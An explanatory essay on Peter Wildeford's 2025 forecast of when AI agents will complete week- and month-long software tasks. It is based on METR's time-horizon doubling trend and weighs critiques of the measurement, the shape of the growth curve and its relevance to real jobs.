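# Peter Wildeford's 2025 forecast of when AI will complete week-long and month-long tasks

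## What did METR measure in March 2025, and what trend did it find?

In spring 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford published "Forecaster reacts: METR's bombshell paper about AI acceleration", an essay estimating when AI will complete software tasks that take a skilled person a working week and when it will complete month-long ones. He also asked what those dates implied for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

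Wildeford extended a trend reported by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do on their own. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

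In late 2025, METR researcher David Rein explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan why METR measured the length of tasks (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). An ordinary benchmark collects tasks of similar difficulty. Models fail nearly all of them at first and pass nearly all of them a few years later, after which the benchmark can't track progress. Anyone comparing models from 2017 and 2025 has to judge by eye how much harder the newer benchmark is. The time a task takes a person provides a single scale, from seconds to days. Rein also wanted to separate length from expertise, because models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions but still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight.

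### From human timings to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, drew 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, supplied seven, each with an eight-hour time limit. One of these is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it, have been scrambled. METR wrote the other 66, which take people between one and thirty seconds; a typical one is to pick which of four files probably contains a password. METR needed these short tasks to measure the oldest models in the study, from 2019 and 2020, which fail practically everything that takes a person a minute or more.

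| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a trading simulator to run on graphics chips, aiming for a 30-fold speedup | 8 hours |

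METR then had people do the tasks. For the longer ones, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working quickly. METR staff timed themselves on the very short tasks. In total, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

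METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas an ordinary average would give 75 minutes. This limits the effect of a single slow worker. METR excluded failed attempts, which Kwa and colleagues think makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 HCAST tasks with no human times, METR's researchers estimated the length. For RE-Bench, METR instead gave each person eight hours and used their average score as the pass mark for the agents.

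The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. METR converted every result to pass or fail. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not take in enough text to work with the agent software, so METR assigned it zeros on all but the very short tasks.

The last step turns passes and failures into a length. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

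$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, and METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So *h* is the **50% time horizon**, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Tasks that closely resemble each other get less weight in the fit, so that a large group of similar puzzles doesn't dominate it.

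The method comes from educational testing, where statisticians use students' right and wrong answers to estimate both the students' ability and the questions' difficulty. METR instead fixed each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so ability is measured in minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) regard this use of human time as the method's key idea.

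Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was the best model in METR's original study, and it makes a convenient worked example. Its 50% time horizon was about an hour. The abstract of the March 2025 version rounds this to 50 minutes and other accounts of the same result give 59. In March 2026 METR put it at about 55 minutes on the original tasks, with 20 minutes as the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Those two points are enough to fix the curve. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 2.6, which gives these predictions:

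| Human time for the task | Predicted success, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 97% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 26% |
| 4 hours | 12% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

METR's plain-language summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that then-current models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 4% of the time on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems.

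The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need for the task, and it measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. That person is a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer or a new hire. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. METR means a long task to be more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

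Succeeding "half the time" at a given task length falls somewhere between having even odds on every task and always solving half of them while never solving the others. METR later found that GPT-5, on tasks close to its own horizon, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

A 50% success rate is also low for most work, so METR reports an **80% time horizon** as well. In the 2025 paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The two have grown at nearly the same rate, so the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a roughly constant amount of time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts this delay at two doublings, which means agents should be able to do a task with 80% success about 14 months after they can do it with 50% success.

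### The trend since 2019

METR repeated the calculation for every leading model it could still get access to, going back to GPT-2. These are some of the 50% time horizons on the original tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
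| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes |

The horizon grew from two seconds to 56 minutes in six years, which is nearly eleven doublings, or one every just under seven months. METR based its estimate on all the frontier models, not only the first and last. It plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fitted a straight line, which represents steady exponential growth. The March 2025 version of the paper gave a doubling time of 212 days. A revised version, which added two models that OpenAI released that April, gave 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240.

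That interval is surprisingly narrow given how uncertain the individual points are. In a re-estimate published in January, METR (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original tasks between 28 and 94 minutes. But the errors mostly affect all models in the same direction. If METR happened to pick tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, and the line would shift upward without getting steeper. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's horizon.

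METR estimates a model's time horizon without using its release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential. They don't dispute the trend, but they question whether a tenfold increase in horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, and both fitted the 2019–2025 data poorly.

The rate of growth by early 2025 is much less clear. METR first looked only at models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. Using only the 2024 models, it found a doubling time of about three months. These estimates were too far apart to support a forecast, so METR wrote the very short tasks to extend the record back to 2019.

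The table shows that the recent doubling time depends heavily on the starting model. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. But a November 2023 version of GPT-4 had nearly the same horizon as GPT-4o, and starting from that version gives a doubling time of almost six months. Even the revised paper had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues said they could not tell whether the acceleration was real or noise.

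METR also checked the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, where horizons doubled about every 70 days. This supports the faster pace less strongly than it appears to, because at least part of the result comes from how the benchmark records time. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who already knew the code. When METR had people without that background try four of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, a typical attempt took 33 minutes. If the recorded times for easy tasks are too short, the weaker models' horizons are too short as well, and the growth from weak models to strong ones looks faster than it was.

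In the plain-language summary, METR said it was fairly confident of between one and four doublings a year, which means a doubling time of three to twelve months.

### METR's own dates for month-long tasks

METR extended the trend before Wildeford did, to estimate when AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month, which it counts as 167 working hours. It chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could outperform most experts who had a month for a task would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a workplace's background knowledge much as they do.

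Going from tasks of about one hour to tasks of 167 hours, or a month of work, takes seven and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is a little over four years from February 2025, or mid-2029. The first version of METR's paper gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031, and the revised version centres on mid-2029. For week-long tasks, METR said only that agents would manage a wide range of them if the trend held for another two to four years.

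To get a range of dates, METR altered its data 10,000 times for each source of error, by resampling tasks, runs and models, adding noise to the human times, and changing the settings of the fit. Each altered data set gave a slightly different line and date. The range covers errors in measuring the past, but not the chance that the trend will change or that agents do worse on real work than on test tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from those two possibilities.

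The choice of years affects the forecast more than any of the disturbances do. Using only the 2024 and 2025 models moves the forecast date for the month-long horizon about two and a half years earlier, and the revised paper then puts half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

A large error in the horizons themselves changes the forecast date far less. If METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities so much that every horizon is ten times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could really handle only six-minute tasks. Agents would then need about 3.3 more doublings to make up the difference. At seven months each, those would take 23 months, moving the date from mid-2029 to mid-2031.

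An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast more than an error in the current horizon, because it adds up over every doubling. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, whose 39-minute horizon would have to double eight times to reach a month. At the historical pace, that would take 4.8 years. The date would be about seven months later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

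## What did Wildeford forecast, and how did he reach his dates?

Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and sits on the board of Metaculus, a website where forecasters put probabilities on future events. According to the author's note to *Forecaster reacts* (2025), he has ranked in the top 1% of forecasters every year since 2022, though the note doesn't name the platform.

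In a signed comment on 20 June 2025, Wildeford gave a median forecast of 2030, meaning that he thought the event about as likely to come by then as later, and put less than 10% on 2027. The comment refers only to "timelines", but the event is very probably AGI, since that is what the related public code estimates. He posted the comment under titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario, published that spring, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and titotal is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym.

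Wildeford gave no dates for week-long or month-long tasks in the comment or in a podcast interview that year in which he discussed the essay. The dates for such tasks below illustrate the method and are not his own figures.

### From a doubling time to a date

The code is public as *METR Timelines Model*, and its installation instructions point to an account called peterhurford, the name under which Wildeford posts on the forum LessWrong. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The uncertain inputs are how long a task AI can do now, how long a task it would need to do, and how fast it is improving. In its simplest form, each run works out a date like this:

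$$\text{date} = \text{start} + T \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{H}\right)$$

*H* is the current time horizon, *L* is the required task length and *T* is the doubling time. The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from *H* to *L*. Across many runs, the median is the date by which half have reached the target, and the early end of the range is the date by which a tenth have.

As an illustration, the starting horizon could be 59 minutes in late February 2025, one of the published figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A 40-hour task is about 41 times as long, so reaching it takes 5.3 doublings. At seven months each, those take a little over 37 months.

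| Target, at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | April 2028 | December 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| One working year (2,004 hours) | 11.0 | July 2031 | October 2028 |

Switching between the two paces moves the date for week-long tasks by 16 months and the date for year-long tasks by almost three years. Someone who is unsure about both the pace and the required task length therefore gets a very wide range of dates. It would run from around the end of 2026, for month-long tasks at the fast end of METR's range (a doubling every three months), to early 2036, for year-long tasks at the slow end (a doubling every twelve months).

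*AGI Timelines Model (METR)*, an app in another user's copy of the repository, uses both METR's paper and Wildeford's essay. It takes 100,000 random draws by default and lets people change several more inputs. Its settings aren't necessarily Wildeford's, but they show other choices involved in this kind of forecast.

One of them is reliability. The AI 2027 team started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, according to titotal. With that starting point and seven-month doublings, AI would reach 80% reliability on week-long tasks in June 2029 and on month-long tasks in August 2030. It would therefore reach 80% reliability on week-long tasks in about the same month as 50% reliability on month-long tasks.

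Another setting controls acceleration. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 50% date for month-long tasks moves from June 2029 to April 2028. The app also has settings for task complexity and for an "elicitation boost", presumably the extra performance developers can get from an existing model with better tools and prompting.

Wildeford thought that fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to his forecast than to AI 2027, but he conceded one, that he hadn't allowed for enough uncertainty about the type of curve. This concession is substantial because drawing thousands of different doubling times doesn't help much if the horizon stops growing exponentially. His range was therefore probably too narrow, though he didn't say in his comment whether it should extend earlier or later.

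### How long a task counts as AGI?

Forecasting AGI from METR's data requires an assumption about what task length would amount to AGI, because the data doesn't determine it. One of METR's authors, discussing the paper online, mentioned its argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the forecaster has to pick a finite length and treat it as close enough.

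Forecasters who agree on nearly everything else choose very different task lengths. The AI 2027 forecasters wanted to date a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. According to titotal, Eli Lifland set the required task length at ten years of human work, and a colleague set it at a month and a half. Those lengths are 6.3 doublings apart, or 3.7 years if task length doubles every seven months.

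If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every seven months from 59 minutes, it will pass two working months at the start of 2030 and reach about six by the end of that year. That sounds like a plausible threshold for AGI, though a demanding one for an agent that fails half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, it will already be almost twelve working years at the start of 2030. Two forecasters can therefore share a median of 2030 for AGI if the one who expects faster progress also sets a much higher bar.

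The low probability of AGI in 2027 is easier to understand, because even the faster column of the table reaches only month-long tasks that year, with a 50% chance of success. For AGI to arrive that year, the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double quickly, the task length required for AGI would have to be short, and success on METR's tasks would have to carry over to ordinary work without much delay.

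In the interview, Wildeford called AI 2027 excellent and meticulous work, and also science fiction. He meant that it described a future worth preparing for, but was very unlikely to come true in full because each event in the story depends on the one before. He preferred to give a range, as a weather forecaster does, and said that anyone who claimed to know what AI would do year by year didn't know what they were talking about.

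Wildeford did give a year for his own work, forecasting. In 2021 he had written a Metaculus question on when an AI program would forecast better than people do on the site. By the time of the interview, the site's users gave even odds of this happening by 2031, and Wildeford roughly agreed. He already relied on AI to gather the evidence on a question and sort it into reasons for and against. But he hadn't seen an AI spot something the conventional view had missed and turn out to be right. He thought some of his own best forecasts came from doing this.

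### Why software may be a poor guide to other work

In *Forecaster reacts*, Wildeford guessed that progress in software engineering overstates progress towards AGI. Automated tests can check code, so a model in training can make thousands of attempts and learn from whether each one worked. Most other work doesn't provide this kind of automatic feedback.

In the interview, Wildeford said that METR's tasks are clearly defined and self-contained, and that the agent works on them alone while nothing around it changes. People at work have to coordinate with each other and often have to decide what they're trying to do. They also get much less feedback. An agent whose program crashes sees an error message and can use it to write the next version. Wildeford contrasted this with the interview he was giving, because he wouldn't find out whether it had gone well until it was too late to change anything.

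This is a reason to put AGI later than the software trend alone suggests. A reader on Hacker News replied that forecasters give coding skill so much weight because AI that writes good software speeds up AI research, not because they treat it as a measure of AGI. Wildeford also said in the interview that AI programmers might help build stronger AI and start a runaway feedback loop. That would bring AGI sooner, and METR's 2025 data can't show whether this effect outweighs the reason for a later date.

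Wildeford also did not want listeners to dismiss the METR result, because models were succeeding at tasks they used to fail and developers had only just begun training them to act as agents. He had worked as a software engineer for several years and said AI could already do many software tasks better than he could.

### From capable AI to automated work

Wildeford also used METR's data to map out when AI might automate jobs more generally. His scenarios ranged from AI taking everyone's jobs within a few years to AI having little effect for a long time.

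He doubted that the change would be gradual, because more capable AI comes out while companies are still adopting existing systems, and the effects of both add up. He expected the first effects to be hard to see, since a company can hire fewer people or leave a post empty when someone quits, without firing anyone. So he suggested watching job openings, which might fall well before unemployment rises.

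Even if Wildeford's date for month-long tasks is correct, it is uncertain how many jobs will disappear, and when. He said that there was much less need for translators now that AI could do at least 90% of translation. The interviewer replied that translator employment seemed to be going up. Wildeford wasn't sure that was true, but suggested that when something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that total employment in the field rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. He added that cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did without reducing bank employment overall.

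### The signs he watched for in 2025

Wildeford called 2025 "a pretty key make-or-break year" and named two things to check at the end of it.

The first was whether AI agents had become useful for everyday errands. At the time of the interview, he hadn't managed to get one to book a hotel room. If agents could handle flights, hotels and groceries by December, he would expect them to move on to much more complex work within a few years, roughly as METR's trend implies. If they were still as poor as in the spring, widespread effects on jobs might take several decades instead of several years.

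The second was whether models kept getting much better at mathematics and science. Developers had recently made large gains with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and nobody yet knew how much more improvement the method would bring. If the gains stayed strong, he would expect even faster ones over the following years. If they tailed off, he thought progress would be much slower or would have to wait for new ideas.

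## Which assumptions does the forecast depend on, and do they hold?

Extending METR's trend to week-long and month-long tasks works only if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady pace and METR has measured that pace correctly. Using the trend to predict when AI will do a month of somebody's job also requires the two weakest assumptions, that a 50% success rate is good enough and that jobs resemble METR's test tasks.

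### The shape of the curve

Kwa and colleagues chose a steady exponential because it fits the data closely with only two adjustable numbers. They had 12 frontier models, too few to support anything more complicated. They also considered a curve that eventually levels off, but its early part looks just like an exponential, so data from before a slowdown can't show when the slowdown will come.

In *Timelines Forecast*, the AI 2027 forecasters Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a 40–45% probability that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They gave steady exponential growth about the same probability, and slowing growth 10%. Their main argument for superexponential growth is that going from one-day to two-day projects seems harder for people than going from one-month to two-month projects, because someone who can run a month-long project already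 has most of the skills for a longer one. They also pointed to the faster doublings of 2024 and 2025, but acknowledged that there were few data points.

titotal doubts the argument about skills. An amateur can get through a week's work by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent speed-up could also be a move to a faster but steady pace, or a one-off gain from training models to act as agents.

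Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, which has a drastic consequence. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, the total time for all the doublings is

$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.81\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{0.1} = 10\,T$$

Infinitely many doublings therefore take only ten times as long as the first. Lifland and Jurkovic set the first doubling at 4.5 months, so their horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. As titotal points out, that date is the same for any starting horizon, even a nanosecond.

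An infinite horizon is conceivable, and METR argues that AGI would have one. If that's right, growth in the horizon has to become superexponential at some point before AGI, but it doesn't follow that this happens before AI can complete month-long tasks.

The effect of the curve's shape depends on how far ahead the target is. These dates start from a 59-minute horizon in late February 2025, with a first doubling of seven months:

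| Each later doubling takes | One working week | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 | February 2029 |
| The same time | April 2028 | June 2029 | July 2031 |
| 10% more time than the last | January 2029 | February 2031 | December 2035 |

The dates are less than a year and a half apart for week-long tasks but almost seven years apart for year-long tasks, which are closer to what many forecasters mean by AGI.

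METR's data were not enough to tell which row was right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same points, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030, the horizon is infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

More elaborate models have the same weakness. Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, discusses a later model from the AI 2027 team in a January 2026 METR note. Changing only the parameter that sets how superexponential growth is can move that model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

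### The case for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

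This comparison favours the sigmoid for reasons unrelated to how horizons will grow. The sigmoid has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same whether a model's horizon is two hours or two seconds, so the newest models dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

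The simple sigmoid also has an implausibly low ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which is around June 2025 for this curve, and models released around then had horizons of a little over an hour and a half. The curve would then level off at about three and a half hours. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes when that model came out in November 2025, although the error bars ran from under two hours to over twenty.

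Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies that each follow a sigmoid: the base language model and the reasoning training that developers added from late 2024. It puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The product can look exponential for years because one technology takes off as the other slows down. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so later results can test the model.

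On this account, extending METR's line assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning was. Ge and colleagues don't claim to know whether they will, but call continued exponential growth plausible. Kwa and colleagues raised a related concern about computing power. Developers used at least 10,000 times as much to train the leading models of 2025 as they had for GPT-2, and may not be able to repeat that increase within five years. Kwa and colleagues expected this to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, with better algorithms partly compensating.

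### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR's estimates for recent models depend on a small number of tasks. During 2025 the longest horizons were between one and four hours, and only 14 of the original tasks take people that long, according to *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but failed all six that take two to four hours. Those six failures pulled its 50% horizon down to about an hour. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. METR has published descriptions of its tasks, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, even unintentionally.

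A METR employee replied that the trend stays exponential if one fits another kind of curve to each model's successes and failures. Another reader used a method that assumes no particular curve and got wider error bars but a similar trend. Neither check covers the choice of tasks, which does affect the estimated doubling time. When METR added and revised tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

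The biggest gap in METR's data is on long tasks. After that revision, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. None of the original tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so even the forecast for week-long tasks is about work longer than anything METR had tested.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the data are too poor to support any conclusion. He matched 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks to METR's records of which tasks are public. Eleven of the matched groups had public solutions, which models may have memorised, and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would make recent horizons too long, but they would make the trend too steep only if newer models had memorised more of them. That is possible, but Witkin doesn't show it.

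He also objects to how METR timed people. It recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, ended up with about three successful timings per task, and paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Only the fastest person on each task got a bonus for speed. While hourly pay could make the times too long, METR also excluded failed attempts, which could make them too short. The pay scheme added to that second bias by encouraging people to give up on hard tasks.

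The most telling evidence on human times comes from five real issues in one of METR's own repositories, on which Kwa and colleagues compared the maintainers with outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer wrote simple comments in ten files in under five minutes, while a contractor needed 93 minutes for the same job and AI agents failed it in all of about 30 attempts. The agents' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict. So a one-hour horizon means an hour's work for a capable newcomer, which might be 3 to 12 minutes' work for someone who knows the code.

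If the ratio of contractors' to maintainers' completion times were the same for every task, it would shift the trend line without changing the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, agents would match any given length of a maintainer's work 16 to 29 months later than they matched the same length of a contractor's work. Witkin argues that the ratio varies with task length, because nobody can do a three-second task much faster than anyone else, while an expert can save hours on a long one. Kwa replies in his note that task lengths span a range of about 10,000-fold, so errors related to length would barely affect the doubling time.

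This holds for small errors but not for one as large as METR found. Suppose the two-second tasks are timed correctly but the hour-long tasks really take six minutes. Then growth from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a little over seven doublings instead of nearly eleven, and the doubling time rises from seven months to almost ten. But the gap between newcomers and people who already know the code probably narrows again on very long tasks because, as Lifland and Jurkovic note, a newcomer with a month to spend has time to learn the code. This objection therefore weakens claims about what AI could do in 2025 more than it weakens the forecast for month-long tasks.

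### What 50% success is worth

If an agent succeeds at half of its week-long tasks, someone has to check which ones it got right. This is fine when checking is easy, as when testing whether a program runs fast enough. More than 80% of the successful runs in METR's study cost less than a tenth of an engineer's pay for the same task, so a company could afford several attempts. But retrying only helps on tasks the agent sometimes completes, and most of the value disappears if checking a week's work takes days.

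The 50% horizon is four to six times longer than the 80% horizon, so at the historical pace AI would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after reaching 50%. Even 80% is too low for some work. Kwa writes that automating tasks where errors are costly and hard to spot may require success rates of 98% or more. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) extended METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 99% and got a horizon of less than a minute, roughly 100 times shorter than the model's 50% horizon. At the historical pace, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by almost four years, and AI would reach 99% success on week-long tasks in early 2032.

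These figures are very rough because METR can't measure reliability that high. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The 80% figure isn't a fully separate measurement, because METR fits a single curve to each model's results. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter estimated 80% horizon.

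People fail at tasks too. If METR applied its method to the people it timed, their 50% horizon would be only about an hour and a half, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, since many people gave up early or lacked the right expertise. Human failures mean that an agent doesn't need to succeed 99% of the time to match a person, but an agent that succeeds half the time still isn't dependable.

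### From test tasks to jobs

METR scores its tasks automatically, but a lot of work can pass an automatic test and still be unusable. In August 2025 METR measured this gap on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), close to what its one-hour horizon would suggest.

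METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged whether the projects could accept them unchanged. None was good enough.

| Problem | 4 submissions that passed the tests | 11 submissions that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

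The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission, and 26 minutes for those that had passed automatic scoring. This evidence is limited because only four submissions passed, the repair times are guesses, both projects have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic agent. Still, the submissions that passed had nearly as many problems with tests, documentation and formatting as the ones that failed, which suggests that automatic scores are a poor measure of the rest of the job.

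METR also tried to measure how messy its original tasks were, using 16 features such as unclear scoring, a changing environment or the need to coordinate with others. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, whereas writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. On tasks under an hour, though, success rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Agents therefore seem to reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve about as fast, at least when the tasks are only mildly messy.

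Ho makes a different objection, that real tasks come bundled with other tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and language models write quickly and well, yet people still write their own. Ho went through emails he had received and asked what would have stopped an AI from answering them. It would have needed to know whether he was interested in a possible job and when he was free, or what he and a colleague had said in person about a project. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations raises problems of privacy and social norms that better models don't solve.

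Kwa's January note concedes much of this. Among the things he says a time horizon doesn't show are:

- **Ability in other fields.** Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models see poorly.
- **Which tasks people can hand over.** An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't take on every task under eight hours, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. The agent may need help half as often but get into more complicated trouble when it does.
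- **What a very long horizon would mean.** Every METR task is self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. With a three-year horizon, an AI might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or might need no manager at all. METR has no tasks that could distinguish the two.

Wildeford stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and by the extrapolation to month-long software tasks, which he now expects AI to complete in 2030. In a comment on Ho's essay, he predicted that AI would find more economically realistic tasks harder by a constant factor but improve at them at similar rates. If so, a field where AI's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter would lag software by three to four years. But he had also found that the rate of improvement varies significantly between fields, so assuming a fixed delay may be optimistic.

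Forecasters can allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work by requiring a longer horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks of about six months, but he raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, largely because those tasks leave out so much of real work. The 20-fold increase is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it adds two and a half years at the historical pace.

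Better models haven't closed the gap yet. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on its staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to the group's *Our latest work*.

### Why software skill may matter more than the rest

People who expect AGI soon can accept nearly all of this and still think software is the right thing to measure, because AI research depends on programming. If agents can do that programming, laboratories will improve their models faster, including at emails, spreadsheets and other tasks METR didn't test. It then wouldn't matter much if agents couldn't do an accountant's job in 2028, because they could help build agents that can.

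How much AI agents would speed up research is uncertain, because laboratories also need computing power to run experiments. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that agents that often do tasks of several hours with little help might make researchers 50% more productive. After allowing for limited computing power, they expected algorithms to improve only about 15% faster. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress, so overall progress would speed up by 7 or 8%, shortening a seven-month doubling time to six and a half months.

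They expected a much larger effect from a superhuman coder, but their model of the steps in between had problems. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied a speed-up since 2022 far greater than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a coding error that had exaggerated the effect and shifted their median date by about nine months. Ho thinks disagreement over how much limited computing power slows research explains much of the difference between short and long AGI forecasts.

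Kwa and colleagues expect AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which is about when agents could do week-long tasks. At the historical pace, month-long tasks would follow only 14 months later. So if automated research starts speeding up AI progress then, it can bring month-long tasks forward by at most 14 months, however large the speedup. It could bring AGI forward by years, because AGI may still be many doublings of the time horizon away.

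## How does the forecast compare with results up to December 2026?

By November 2026, the leading AI models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every seven months from February 2025, AI would have reached that point in April 2028, about 17 months later than it did. Doubling every four months would have put the date in December 2026, about a month later than it happened.

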